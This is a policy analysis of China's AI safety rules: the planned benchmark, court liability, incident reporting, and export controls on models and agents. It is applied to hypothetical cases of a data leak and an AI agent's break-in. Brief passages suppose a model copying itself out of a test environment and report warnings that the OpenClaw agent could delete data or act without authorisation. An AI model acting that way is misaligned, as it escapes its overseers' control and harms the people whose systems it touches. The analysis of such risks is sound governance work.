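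On 13 July 2026, a research centre under MIIT began recruiting companies and experts for an AI safety benchmark, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). The benchmark will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. It will combine automated stress tests with human oversight and include "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards.

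The centre said that current frameworks did not meet the complex needs of safety governance. But its planned benchmark would cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in GB/T 45654-2025, which the centre also helped to draft. If the lists are the same, the benchmark would test the old risks more thoroughly without adding tests for dangerous capabilities. The benchmark is still a project, and so far no developer has to take part.

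The ethics-review rules of April 2026, by contrast, impose a duty that may extend to models intended only for export. A review committee could ask about hacking or biology, which the standard test does not cover. But the developer sets up the committee, so its review is a weaker check than a test by a regulator.

AI Safety in China concludes that the new Article 20 on AI in the amended Cybersecurity Law places no new obligations on developers. The article is in the chapter on what the state will support and promote. It commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethics guidelines and strengthening risk monitoring and safety oversight. It has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Regulation China Sets 24 Civil Liability Rules*. The law's older security duties for companies that run networks in China still apply.

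### Liability after harm

A developer that skips a recommended safeguard may still be liable for the resulting harm. On 7 September 2026, China's Supreme People's Court issued an opinion with 24 provisions on AI disputes. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the opinion is a judicial policy document, which creates no new law but carries considerable weight with the lower courts that apply the existing codes.

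Liability is fault-based by default under Article 1165 of the Civil Code, so the victim generally has to prove that the developer was at fault. To decide this, judges should consider how autonomous and transparent the system is, what risks it carries, what the parties did to prevent harm and how far they could foresee and control it. The opinion does not set levels of care, but the list suggests that a developer owes more care for an agent that acts alone than for a chatbot that answers questions. Stricter liability applies only where another law provides for it. In vehicle cases, for instance, the victim can base a claim on a defect. Internet Info Agency's *Supreme Court Issues First Judicial Rules on AI* (2026) reports that courts should support claims against manufacturers or sellers when a defect and a driver's fault together cause an accident.

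An earlier case shows how little the duty of care can require. In June 2025 a chatbot gave a user the wrong address for a university campus, insisted it was right, promised 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and invited the user to sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued and lost, as Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, recounts. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI“Hallucinations”* (2026), the court found that the company had taken enough care by using accuracy measures common in the industry and warning users about mistakes.

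The German company in Incident B could try to sue the developer in Hangzhou under these rules. Zhao's account mentions no bar on foreign claimants and no special help for them. But the court might not apply Chinese tort law, because under China's 2010 choice-of-law statute, courts generally apply the law of the place where the wrong occurred, which here could be Germany.

If Chinese law did apply, the main difficulty would be proof, because the developer has the logs. Zhao notes that in copyright cases, courts may require a developer that denies infringement to produce its training records, but a break-in is a different kind of claim. The developer could also argue, as in the campus case, that it did what others in the industry do. That defence may be strong if the whole industry does little. AI Safety in China reports that a think tank affiliated with the Chinese state tested coding models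 and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks.

Giving notice might help in other cases, since a provider may be liable if it fails to act promptly after being properly notified that its service is generating content that violates personality rights, such as a person's reputation or likeness. CADE's *China’s Supreme People’s Court issues AI-generated content guidelines* adds that courts may grant injunctions against AI-generated content that threatens serious and irreversible harm. These rules fit the case of a woman in Berlin whose face appears in a sexual deepfake much better than that of a company whose network an AI agent has entered.

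The foreign victims of Incident A would also be in a stronger position, because Article 69 of the Personal Information Protection Law reverses the burden of proof. The developer must show that it was not at fault for harm caused by its handling of personal data. The law covers data processing inside China, whatever the nationality of the people whose data is processed.

### Does China already have a gate for dangerous models?

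Compliance Week's *China's “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) takes the optimistic view in its title that China already has a way to control the release of models like Mythos. Mythos is a family of models from the American company Anthropic with strong hacking abilities. There is a good case for this view. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can require an assessment before launch, hundreds of services have already been through the filing process, and developers are supposed to update their question banks every month. The CAC could presumably add tests for hacking or biology without waiting for a comprehensive AI law.

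The other view is that the required checks cover the wrong things. Sheehan and Singer write that China's binding AI rules have been driven mainly by the desire to control politically sensitive content, with privacy and discrimination as secondary concerns. The contents of the question bank support this. The framework covers frontier risks at length and in an increasingly well-informed way, but it is voluntary. Chinese experts also disagree about how urgent these risks are. AI Safety in China reports that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the near-term likelihood was low. A later issue reports that by September 2026, China's AI regulator was flagging both loss of control and biological risks.

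The second view describes the current rules better. China already has a system that could be used to screen models, and adapting it would probably be quicker than building a new one, but passing today's test is little evidence of whether a model can run a cyberattack. Even a much better test would leave a loophole. Chinese legal and industry experts write in *Science* that China's rules focus on service providers and exempt research and the open-sourcing of models. AI Safety in China notes that the same experts want a more cautious approach to frontier models because of the "extreme risks" of misuse.

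### What is mandatory for a service offered only abroad

If the Hangzhou developer blocks users in mainland China and sells its API only in Germany and California, most of these safeguards become optional.

| Rule | Legal force | Duty for a service offered only abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Safety assessment and filing under the 2023 Measures | Binding | None, on the usual reading |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | Recommended standard | None |
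| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Guidance | None |
| MIIT-backed benchmark | Under development | None |
| Ethics-review rules | Binding | Probably a review, if the developer does the research in China |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | Binding, but directed at the state | None |
| Cybersecurity Law, general security duties | Binding | Security of the network in China |
| Supreme People's Court opinion | Guidance for courts | No duty before launch; possible liability after harm |

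The developer must secure its servers and probably must also submit the project to an ethics committee. It has other firm obligations only if the literal reading of the deep synthesis rules is right. Chinese law does not clearly require the developer to test, before selling access to the model, whether the model can break into a German company's systems. The Berlin firm can ask for such a test in its contract, along with the results of the GB/T 45654-2025 assessment if the developer has done one.

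## Which AI incidents must be reported in China, to whom and how fast?

A Hangzhou developer that sells its model only abroad can skip the pre-launch tests, but it still has to report serious failures of its own systems, usually within four hours. The duty comes from the National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures (the Reporting Measures), which the CAC issued in September 2025. They took effect on 1 November, are binding, and apply to networks in China, wherever the users are. But the CAC designed them for outages, leaks and hacked websites, and they are poorly suited to incidents in which an AI agent attacks someone else's computers.

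The duty to report predates the Reporting Measures. Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) explains that the measures create no substantive obligations beyond those in the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. They mainly add thresholds, deadlines and a list of what a report must contain.

### Who has to report

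Article 2 covers network operators that build or operate networks in China, or provide services through them. An operator is a network's owner, its manager or a company that provides services over it. *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules*, a guide by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, points out that the Cybersecurity Law defines a network as almost any system of computers that collects, stores or processes information, so the company's industry doesn't matter.

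The Reporting Measures mostly don't cover overseas hosting. For example, an American cloud firm that runs downloaded Chinese weights in Virginia for American customers has no network in China. Foreign companies must report, however, if they operate networks or provide online services in China, according to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025). It is less clear whether the Measures cover a Frankfurt server that a Chinese developer's staff manage from Hangzhou, because the company manages the network but the network is abroad.

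### Must the harm fall on China?

Under the *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, an incident must harm networks, information systems, or the data and applications in them, and must also have a negative effect on "the country, society, and economy" (CBL Translations' English version of the 14 articles). The harm can come from an attack, human error, a vulnerability, a technical fault or a natural disaster.

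Harm to the German economy alone would probably not meet the definition. The definition doesn't say that the effect must be felt in China, but "the country" in a Chinese regulation ordinarily means China, and the annex that grades incidents refers repeatedly to national security and social order. The Cybersecurity Law also protects China when it applies abroad, since Article 77, as amended, lets the authorities pursue foreign organisations and individuals that endanger China's cybersecurity, according to JETRO's *「サイバーセキュリティ法（2025年改正）」および「国家サイバーセキュリティインシデント報告管理弁法」の要点整理と対応策* (2026), a guide from Japan's trade promotion agency.

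MIIT's emergency plan for data security incidents in industry and information technology has a wider definition. It includes incidents that harm the lawful rights of individuals or organisations, without mentioning their nationality, so it clearly covers a leak of German users' chats from a server in Hangzhou. The plan applies to incidents that occur in China, so it doesn't cover a break-in at a company in Germany.

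### Four grades of severity

The annex sorts incidents into four grades. An incident generally reaches a grade if it meets any one of the conditions for it. These are the thresholds most relevant to an AI company, as Morgan Lewis translates them:

| Condition | Relatively large | Major | Particularly major |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens whose personal information leaks | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million |
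| Direct economic loss | 5 million yuan | 20 million yuan | 100 million yuan |
| Outage of an entire critical infrastructure system | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 6 hours |
| Outage of such a system's main functions | 30 minutes | 3 hours | 24 hours |
| Views of illegal content on a hacked site or platform | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |

Theft of "important data" can also fall into any of the three grades, depending on how seriously it threatens national security and social stability. Any incident below these grades is "general". For the lowest outage thresholds, JETRO gives 30 minutes and two hours, as in the CAC's 2023 draft, while DLA Piper (2025) and Morgan Lewis give 10 and 30 minutes.

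Lawyers disagree about whether "general" incidents, the lowest grade, must be reported. Latham & Watkins' *China’s CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures* argues that the deadlines apply to every incident that meets the definition, whatever its grade. Zhong Lun, Morgan Lewis and JETRO say that only incidents in the top three grades must be reported. Their reading is better because Article 4, in CBL Translations' version, first tells operators to grade the incident and then lists only those three grades for reporting.

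None of the thresholds is based on what a model did or could do. If an attacker altered a public chatbot so that it spread illegal content, the incident could become reportable after 10,000 views. That threshold requires an attack, so it would not apply if the chatbot produced the same content because of poor training.

### One hour, two hours or four

Summaries of the Reporting Measures variously give deadlines of 30 minutes, one hour and four hours. All these figures are in the rules, but they apply to different bodies. The CAC's published answers to reporters set them out:

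| Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Next step for major and particularly major incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators, where critical information infrastructure is involved | The authority in charge of protecting it, and the police | 1 hour | That authority tells the national CAC and the Ministry of Public Security within 30 minutes |
| Central government bodies and their directly affiliated units | Their own department's cyberspace office | 2 hours | That office tells the national CAC within 1 hour |
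| All other operators | The provincial CAC office | 4 hours | The provincial office tells the national CAC within 1 hour |

The 30-minute deadline therefore applies to an authority that passes a report on, although JETRO's table lists it as a deadline for companies. The CAC expects operators to report before their deadlines if they can.

The hypothetical Hangzhou developer would have four hours to report, unless the authorities had designated its systems as critical infrastructure. Zhong Lun counts the four hours from when the company detects the incident, so if a leak goes unnoticed for a month, the four hours start only when the company discovers it. The developer must also follow any reporting rules for its industry and promptly tell the police if it suspects a crime.

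### What goes into the report

Article 7 lists what the operator has to provide:

- its name and basic details of the affected system
- when and where the incident happened, its type and grade, the harm so far and the steps taken, plus the ransom demand if there is one
- how the incident may develop
- a first analysis of the cause
- leads for an investigation, such as possible attackers, their route and the weaknesses they used
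- planned measures and any request for help
- what it has done to preserve the scene

If the operator can't establish the cause or likely effects in time, it can send the first two items and add the rest later. Among the guides, CBL Translations gives 24 hours for the rest, JETRO gives 72 and Zhong Lun says only "in a timely manner", so a careful company would plan for 24. Within 30 days of finishing its response, the operator must also send a full review covering the causes, the damage, who was responsible and what it has learned.

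The reporting form that JETRO reproduces has boxes for incident types such as malicious programs, cyberattacks, equipment failures and "abnormal" incidents. It has no box for AI and no field for the model or version involved. A developer could include this information in the free text, but an official counting incidents involving AI agents would have to read each form.

Companies can report through the 12387 hotline, a website, email, fax or two channels on the messaging app WeChat. Article 6 also encourages other organisations and individuals to report significant incidents. The translated article does not limit this to people in China, so a German victim could email a report, but the CAC would have no stated duty to reply.

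### Penalties

The Reporting Measures contain no fines of their own and leave punishment to other laws. Under the amended Cybersecurity Law, a company that neglects its security duties faces a fine of up to 10 million yuan if the consequences are severe, such as a large data leak. The staff responsible face fines of up to 1 million yuan each. According to JETRO, the authorities can now fine a company for any breach of these duties. Previously, they could do so only if the company had refused to correct the problem or had caused harm. Zhong Lun warns that failing to report may also violate the Personal Information Protection Law, which allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover.

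An operator faces a heavier penalty if it reports an incident late, reports it falsely or conceals it, and this leads to serious harm. Article 11 also offers leniency, and possibly a full exemption, to an operator that had reasonable protections, followed its emergency plan, reduced the damage and reported on time. An operator unsure whether an incident is large enough to require a report therefore has a good reason to report it.

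### Emergency guidelines for generative AI

The Reporting Measures don't mention AI, but TC260 has written separate emergency-response guidelines for generative AI services. Digital Policy Alert dates the draft to 18 December 2024 and the adoption of the final text to 15 September 2025.

*AI Safety in China* describes three kinds of incident. Content incidents involve illegal or harmful output, and TC260's examples include a model that shares hacking techniques. Data incidents include leaks, tampering and poisoned training data. Attacks include tampering with the model and flooding the service until it stops. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) lists ten categories, including these three. The categories come from the national standard on which the CAC based its four grades.

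The guidelines also set four levels of severity. A company judges the level by the importance of the affected service and data, its business losses and the harm to society. AI misinformation on a scale that threatens national security would be at the top level, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data would be at the second.

The response has four stages, which follow China's general system for handling disasters. The company first prepares by forming a response team, running drills and keeping its test questions up to date. It then monitors the model's inputs, outputs and parameters, with automatic alerts. When something goes wrong, it grades the incident, contains it (for example, by suspending the service or retraining the model) and notifies the regulators. Afterwards, it audits what happened and revises its plans.

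The guidelines are not binding. TC260 publishes them in its series of Practice Guides, and a 2026 draft from the same series describes these as technical documents that provide guidance on standards. They rank below even a recommended national standard such as GB/T 45654-2025. Notifying regulators is therefore a legal duty only where another rule requires it.

AI Safety in China found only brief references to AI-driven cyberattacks in the guidelines and none to loss of human control or other dangerous misuse. For now, a developer whose model copied itself out of a test environment would probably have to tick "abnormal" or "other" on a form designed for conventional computer failures. This gap is odd because the government's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, as Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025) point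 out. Their paper, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, proposes that developers commit in advance to specific safeguards for models that reach a dangerous level of capability, and that developers and the authorities set up dedicated channels for disclosing incidents.

### Personal data, illegal output and software flaws

Three other duties don't depend on the Reporting Measures' thresholds.

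Article 57 of the Personal Information Protection Law applies when personal information has leaked, or may have leaked, however few people are affected. The company must act immediately to limit the damage and notify the authorities and the individuals. The notice must state what kinds of information were involved, the cause, the possible harm, what the company has done, what people can do to protect themselves and how to contact the company. The company may skip notifying individuals if its measures effectively prevent harm, but the authorities can overrule that decision. JETRO's translation of the article contains no deadline in hours.

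Article 57 refers to individuals and sets no condition of nationality or residence. The law applies to data processing in China, as do the Regulations on Network Data Security Management, in force since January 2025. Foreign users whose chats a company stores in Hangzhou therefore have the same right to be told as users in Shanghai.

Article 14 of China's 2023 Measures on generative AI requires providers to correct and report illegal output. If a user breaks the law with the service, the provider must take steps such as suspending the account, keep the records and report to the authorities. The article sets no deadline.

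Under rules in force since 2021, the maker of a network product must report a software vulnerability to MIIT within two days of learning of it. A flaw in a developer's downloadable app would fall under these rules. They may not cover a database left open by mistake, like the one Wiz found at DeepSeek, which looks more like an error in running a system than a defect in a product. It is also unclear whether they cover jailbreaks. Outsiders can exploit a jailbreak like a software flaw, but it comes from the model's training, and the developer may have no patch to offer.

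### Incident A: do foreigners count as citizens?

In Incident A, the chat records of 1.2 million users leak, but only 300,000 of those users live in China. The threshold for the four-hour reporting duty is one million "citizens", so the duty may depend on whether the 900,000 users elsewhere count.

There is some evidence that foreign users don't count towards the threshold. The grading annex in the 2023 draft referred to people, while translations of the final version refer to citizens. If the CAC changed the word deliberately, it presumably meant Chinese citizens, and the leak would reach the threshold only if at least 700,000 of the users abroad were Chinese nationals. But "citizens' personal information" is a set phrase in Chinese law and part of the name of a criminal offence, so the drafters may have used it without meaning to exclude foreigners. JETRO's summary refers only to a million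 people.

The wording only slightly favours the narrow reading, and a developer would be unwise to rely on it. A chatbot's records don't normally show a user's citizenship, and four hours is too short to find out. The leak could also be reportable if it caused direct losses of 5 million yuan, which is just over 4 yuan for each of the 1.2 million users.

Suppose the developer discovers the leak at 9 a.m. on a Monday. This would be its timetable in China:

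| When | What the developer does | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9 a.m. | Starts its emergency plan and closes the leak | Cybersecurity Law; Personal Information Protection Law |
| Monday, by 1 p.m. | Sends a first report to the CAC's Zhejiang office, if the leak is at least "relatively large" | Reporting Measures |
| As soon as it can | Notifies the data protection authorities and the affected users, including those abroad | Personal Information Protection Law |
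| Promptly, if it suspects a crime | Goes to the police | Reporting Measures |
| Tuesday, by 1 p.m. | Supplies the missing details, if it works to the 24-hour figure | Reporting Measures |
| Wednesday, by 9 a.m. | Reports the flaw to MIIT, if a vulnerability in its own product caused the leak | 2021 vulnerability rules |
| Within 30 days of finishing its response | Sends the full review | Reporting Measures |

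The Zhejiang office wouldn't have to alert the national CAC within an hour, because even 1.2 million citizens would be below the 10 million needed for a "major" incident.

The dispute over citizens affects the deadline more than whether the leak must be reported to the authorities, since Article 57 sets no minimum number of people affected. The developer can write to foreign users who registered for its own app, but it may have to ask the Berlin firm to pass the message on to those who used that firm's product. EU law sets separate deadlines for the 50,000 users in the EU, and Chinese law may limit what the developer can tell a foreign authority.

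### Incident B: a break-in with no victim in China

If the German company in Incident B tells the developer about the AI agent's break-in, also at 9 a.m. on a Monday, the four-hour reporting period probably doesn't start.

The Reporting Measures seem to be about an operator's own systems. The form requires details of the organisation where the incident occurred and the functions of its network, and here the developer's network is working normally. The incident also lacks the effect on China that the definition requires. A loss of more than 5 million yuan at the German company wouldn't make it reportable, because the thresholds are only used to grade events that already meet the definition.

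The other rules don't fill the gap reliably:

- Article 14 of the 2023 Measures would fit well, since a user has committed a crime with the service, but it doesn't apply if the developer sells the API only abroad.
- The instruction to go to the police about suspected crimes could apply on its own terms. However, it appears in the article on reportable incidents, so the developer could argue that it applies only to those.
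- Article 57 would require a notice if personal information had leaked from the developer. In this case any leak is from the German company.
- The vulnerability rules apply if the attacker exploited a flaw in the developer's own product, but not if the agent simply did what its user asked.
- TC260's guidelines would support a voluntary report, at least where the model supplied hacking techniques.

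The developer therefore probably breaks no reporting rule if it closes the attacker's account and tells no Chinese authority. It would have to report if the attacker also took over its servers and the damage there reached one of the thresholds. If the break-in spread to the German company's factory in China, stopped production and caused losses of at least 5 million yuan, the factory's operator, not the developer, would have to report it. The operator may not know which model was used in the attack.

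The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, uses a definition that would cover Incident B. Its report, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), treats any event as an AI incident if the development, use or failure of AI leads to consequences such as injury, property loss or a violation of rights, wherever the victim is. Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax contributed to the report, but its definition has no legal force.

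### What the public learns

None of the 14 articles of the Reporting Measures requires the CAC to publish the reports it receives, statistics about them or the lessons in the final reviews. A foreign customer has no right to see a report about a service it uses, and the Reporting Measures don't require the developer to send the customer a copy.

China's arrangements for sharing this kind of information are weak, as are those of most of the countries that the World Internet Conference assessed. It reviewed 24 countries using evidence publicly available by the end of August 2026, and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. It also found that incident reporting and the exchange of warnings across borders lagged behind other parts of AI governance.

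Chinese authorities publish some warnings about products. In early 2026 the open-source agent OpenClaw spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. Zhang and colleagues describe how the national computer emergency response team, CNCERT, warned that the agent could misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or essential business data. MIIT's vulnerability database carried a separate warning about unauthorised actions and malicious takeovers, and regulators restricted the agent's use in government agencies and state-owned enterprises. A company in Berlin that used OpenClaw could have acted on those warnings, but they covered possible failures and didn't include the number of users who had already reported a loss.

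## Do China's export controls apply to models served abroad?

China's export controls mostly don't apply to a model that runs in Hangzhou and answers questions from Berlin. They apply when the technology itself leaves the country, for example when a developer licenses its model to a German cloud firm. The AI rules are in Announcement No. 48, which the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued on 16 October 2026 (商务部, 2026). Its list of controlled technologies is still a draft, but its duty to register certain exports is binding and took effect that day.

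### The draft list and the duty to register

The draft would extend China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technologies. According to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*, companies may not export a prohibited technology and need a licence to export a restricted one. They can export any other technology freely but must register the contract.

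The two ministries propose adding 40 technologies, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. They would prohibit the export of 14 and restrict the export of the other 26. Comments closed on 15 November. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) found no final catalogue on MOFCOM's pages on 28 October. A final catalogue could appear at any time, so a company should check for it before relying on the draft thresholds.

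Until the revised catalogue takes effect, companies must register before exporting any technology on the draft list, even if the export was already under way on 16 October. The duty applies when:

- a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad
- it licenses technology from China for use abroad
- a foreign entity becomes the technology's owner or takes control of the owner
- MOFCOM specifically asks for registration.

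MOFCOM's spokesperson told reporters on the day of the announcement that exporters have to judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

The third situation resembles the case of Manus, an AI agent developed in China. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) reports that Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025, and that Meta then agreed to buy it for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese authorities prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that it would remain independent. 荣 thinks the case helped bring about the new controls.

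### Which models and agents the draft covers

These are the draft entries that matter most for AI services:

| Technology | Restricted | Prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| Large models, by size or ability | At least 10^26 FLOP of training, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten | None |
| Large models, by training data | Trained on China's "important data" and then offered as a service | Trained on China's "core data" and then offered as a service |
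| Agents | Above set levels of planning, coordination, tool use or rapid decision-making | High-performance agents mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work |
| Cybersecurity | AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities | AI-driven creation and mutation of malicious code |

A model is restricted if it meets any one of the three conditions in the first row. The compute figure is the same one California uses to decide which developers owe safety duties, but in the Chinese draft it determines who needs an export licence.

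The parameter threshold is easier to reach than the compute threshold for many current models, because they use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations per token for each parameter in use. *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (谷, 2026) describes a Singaporean model, based on Alibaba's Qwen, with a pretraining run of 36 trillion tokens. With that much text, a model would have to use about 460 billion parameters per token to reach 10^26 FLOP. The invented Hangzhou model, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, would use about 230 billion of its 2.5 trillion parameters, so it would be well over the parameter threshold at only half the compute threshold. The estimate leaves out training after pretraining, which can add a lot of compute.

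DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) describes the proposed restrictions as more clearly defined. That is true of the parameter count but less so of the top-ten condition. According to Token Runner, a note in the draft refers to mainstream public evaluations at the time of export. Rankings differ between evaluations and change with every major release, so a model that needs a licence in October may not need one in January.

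The data conditions are hard for outsiders to check. China's Data Security Law classifies data as "important" or "core" by how much harm its misuse could do to national security and the public interest, and core data is the more sensitive. A customer abroad can't tell whether a model was trained on either, since China's 2023 Measures on generative AI don't require developers to publish what is in their training data.

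For agents, the draft has unusually detailed thresholds, which 荣 sets out. An agent technology would be restricted if it meets any of these descriptions:

- It breaks a task into a chain of at least 20 steps with at least 80% accuracy, and completes at least 90% of the steps.
- It coordinates at least 60 agents at once, with at least 85% consistency and in no more than twice the time a single agent would take.
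- It can use at least 200 outside tools, picks the right one at least 90% of the time, and succeeds at least 90% of the time when it combines several.

Separate conditions cover fast strategic decisions, such as directing ten or more units with a delay of at most 200 milliseconds and beating 90% of people at standard games. 荣 links these conditions to military uses, though they could also affect companies that build AI for video games.

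All of these thresholds measure what an agent can do. An agent that reliably carries out a 20-step plan would meet the first description even if it refuses to break into a company's network.

### Access is not an export, but local deployment is

MOFCOM's spokesperson said the controls depend mainly on whether restricted technology moves out of China. A developer can therefore offer a restricted model to foreigners through an API, an app, a website or online software without exporting it. The same goes for lightweight versions that run on a user's own device. But installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export.

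The spokesperson also said that technology already made public, through open-source release or academic papers, falls outside the controls. The controls do cover new open-source releases, but these would qualify for an automatic licence, which MOFCOM says will let companies export almost as soon as they file. Automatic licences could also go to Chinese companies that build and run their own data centres abroad and to companies that take part in joint research abroad.

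The relief for published technology covers a lot. 谷 cites MIIT's figure of more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models worldwide. MOFCOM can't recall those copies, and the draft doesn't provide for recalling them.

Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro after the registration duty began. 谷 calls it the largest open model in the world but gives no parameter count. 荣 puts its predecessor, Kimi K3, above 2 trillion parameters, so if 谷 is right, K3.1 Pro must also be above the threshold. In that case, Moonshot should have registered before publishing the weights. 谷's article doesn't mention a registration.

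The exclusion for online services may not be complete. The spokesperson's statement concerned restricted models, but the draft entry on core data prohibits the export of models "offered as a service" after training on such data. It would be risky to assume that selling API access to one of those models is allowed. China also controls dual-use goods and technologies (those with both civilian and military uses) and related services under its Export Control Law. *AI 企业出海（三）* (刘, 蒋 and colleagues, 2026) points out that the two systems run in parallel and only partly overlap, so something excluded from one may still be controlled under the other.

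Because the rules treat access differently from export, developers also have a reason to keep their models in China. They need no licence to serve a model from China, but they would need an ordinary one to let a foreign company host an unpublished restricted model. Foreign authorities, however, can more easily obtain logs from a host on their own territory. The automatic licences for Chinese companies' own data centres abroad reduce the incentive to keep models in China, but they don't cover an independent German host.

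Security fixes could also take longer to reach foreign hosts. A repaired model is a new set of weights, so sending it to a foreign licensee could count as another export. The spokesperson's examples of exports eligible for automatic licences don't include security fixes, although the list is open-ended. A developer that found a dangerous flaw could fix its own API in China immediately, but might have to go through MOFCOM before sending the same fix to the German host.

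### What the registration form collects

Under Announcement No. 48, the main information a company has to register is:

- basic details of the exporter and the recipient
- the destination country or region
- the technology and its intended use
- the expected value of the export.

The announcement doesn't list safety test results, known weaknesses, past incidents or a contact for emergencies. A company can therefore export a model that failed hacking tests and fill in the form truthfully without mentioning the failures.

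The recipient's name could still be useful after an incident, because MOFCOM would know which foreign companies to warn if someone found a backdoor in a model they had licensed. But the announcement contains no procedure for such warnings and doesn't require MOFCOM to pass the information to the CAC. The entry is of little use for open weights, because a public download has no single recipient.

### The DeepSeek and MiniMax registrations

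On 22 October, six days after the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed their registrations. According to 第一财经's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026), the account added that the companies had then completed their open-source releases and overseas licensing, and presented this as evidence that the catalogue was meant to draw boundaries and not simply to hold back exports.

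MiniMax confirmed its own registration the next day. Token Runner reports that MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange it had registered the open-source release and overseas licensing of some of its models. The public evidence for DeepSeek's registration is the state-affiliated account.

ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) calls the registrations an "approval", which a foreign customer could easily take to mean that the authorities had examined the models. Token Runner correctly notes that registration is not a licence. It also differs from the CAC filing, which involves a safety assessment. The two registrations show that the system can process a large developer within days, but they are not evidence of how the models behave.

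### The Hangzhou model and DeepSeek-V4-Pro

The hypothetical Hangzhou model has 2.5 trillion parameters, so the draft would restrict it regardless of its ranking. Its legal position then depends on how people abroad access it.

| How the model reaches users abroad | Registration duty now | If the draft becomes final unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Service from China | None on the usual reading | No export licence |
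| Developer's own servers abroad | Likely if it licenses the model to a foreign subsidiary; unclear if it runs the model itself | Licence, possibly automatic |
| Another company's servers abroad, under a licence | Yes | Ordinary licence |
| First publication of the weights | Probably, as with DeepSeek and MiniMax | Automatic licence |
| Downloads of weights already published | None | Outside the controls |

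The Berlin and California customers use the API, so the developer can keep serving them without registering. In Incident B, the agent that breaks into the German company runs through the same API. The export controls wouldn't have required a check before the developer sold that access, even if the agent could plan far more than 20 steps.

荣 gives DeepSeek-V4-Pro's size as 1.6 trillion parameters, below the threshold, but says that it ranks in the global top ten, which would be enough to make it restricted. 荣 still concludes that the new rules won't limit the model in practice, because DeepSeek has published the full weights under the permissive MIT licence. A company in Virginia can download and host it without involving MOFCOM. An improved version that DeepSeek has not published would need a new assessment.

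Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, by contrast, can't use the exemption, because 荣 puts it above 2 trillion parameters and its weights are not public. Baidu could offer it abroad from China but would need a licence to install it on a foreign customer's servers. These classifications are 荣's own. MOFCOM has not named any models, and Token Runner declined to guess.

### From tiered control to automatic licences

The draft is milder than some earlier ideas. In July 2026, TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* relayed a Financial Times report that MOFCOM was consulting leading AI and chip companies about tighter controls. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* describes options ranging from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. It names Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu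 among the companies involved.

In May, Chen Bing presented a three-tier plan for open models that fell between those extremes. Its middle tier would subject frontier models to both a security assessment and export controls.

The October draft also treats models differently according to their capability, but the announcement doesn't mention a security assessment, the main safeguard in Chen's middle tier. A developer of a frontier model would need an export licence, which would be automatic for an open-source release. The draft doesn't generally ban publishing the most capable models. It limits prohibition to particular data and uses, so even the top-ranked model could qualify for open release.

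There is a case for the milder approach, because open models let a hospital or a small company keep its data on its own machines and let outside researchers examine the weights for flaws. A strict licensing system could also stop developers from publishing fixes. But an automatic licence would skip the security assessment that Chen proposes before publication, which is the last chance to find out whether a model gives useful help with an attack.

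### Are these controls safety regulation?

MOFCOM presents the controls partly as a safety measure. Its spokesperson said hostile groups could use AI-driven malicious code against critical infrastructure, and that China wants to keep AI under human control. Two of the proposed entries directly concern hacking, a risk that the national standard for testing chatbots barely covers. Unlike most of the CAC's rules, the draft also covers models that a developer never offers to the public in China.

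The rest of the draft looks much more like an effort to keep valuable technology at home. The same list includes chip designs, solar manufacturing and the technology behind clusters of more than 10,000 chips. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes Chinese analysts who say the update is meant to protect national security and prevent the outflow of core technologies. 荣 describes a new phase that puts "technology sovereignty" first and calls the listed technologies core national assets.

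How the controls treat each form of access supports this second reading. They don't cover API access, although an attacker in another country can do as much damage through an API as with a licensed copy. Open weights get an automatic licence, although anyone can remove their safeguards. A private licence to a foreign company gets the strictest ordinary treatment. That arrangement may be the easiest to monitor by contract, but it also gives a competitor the most valuable unpublished technology.

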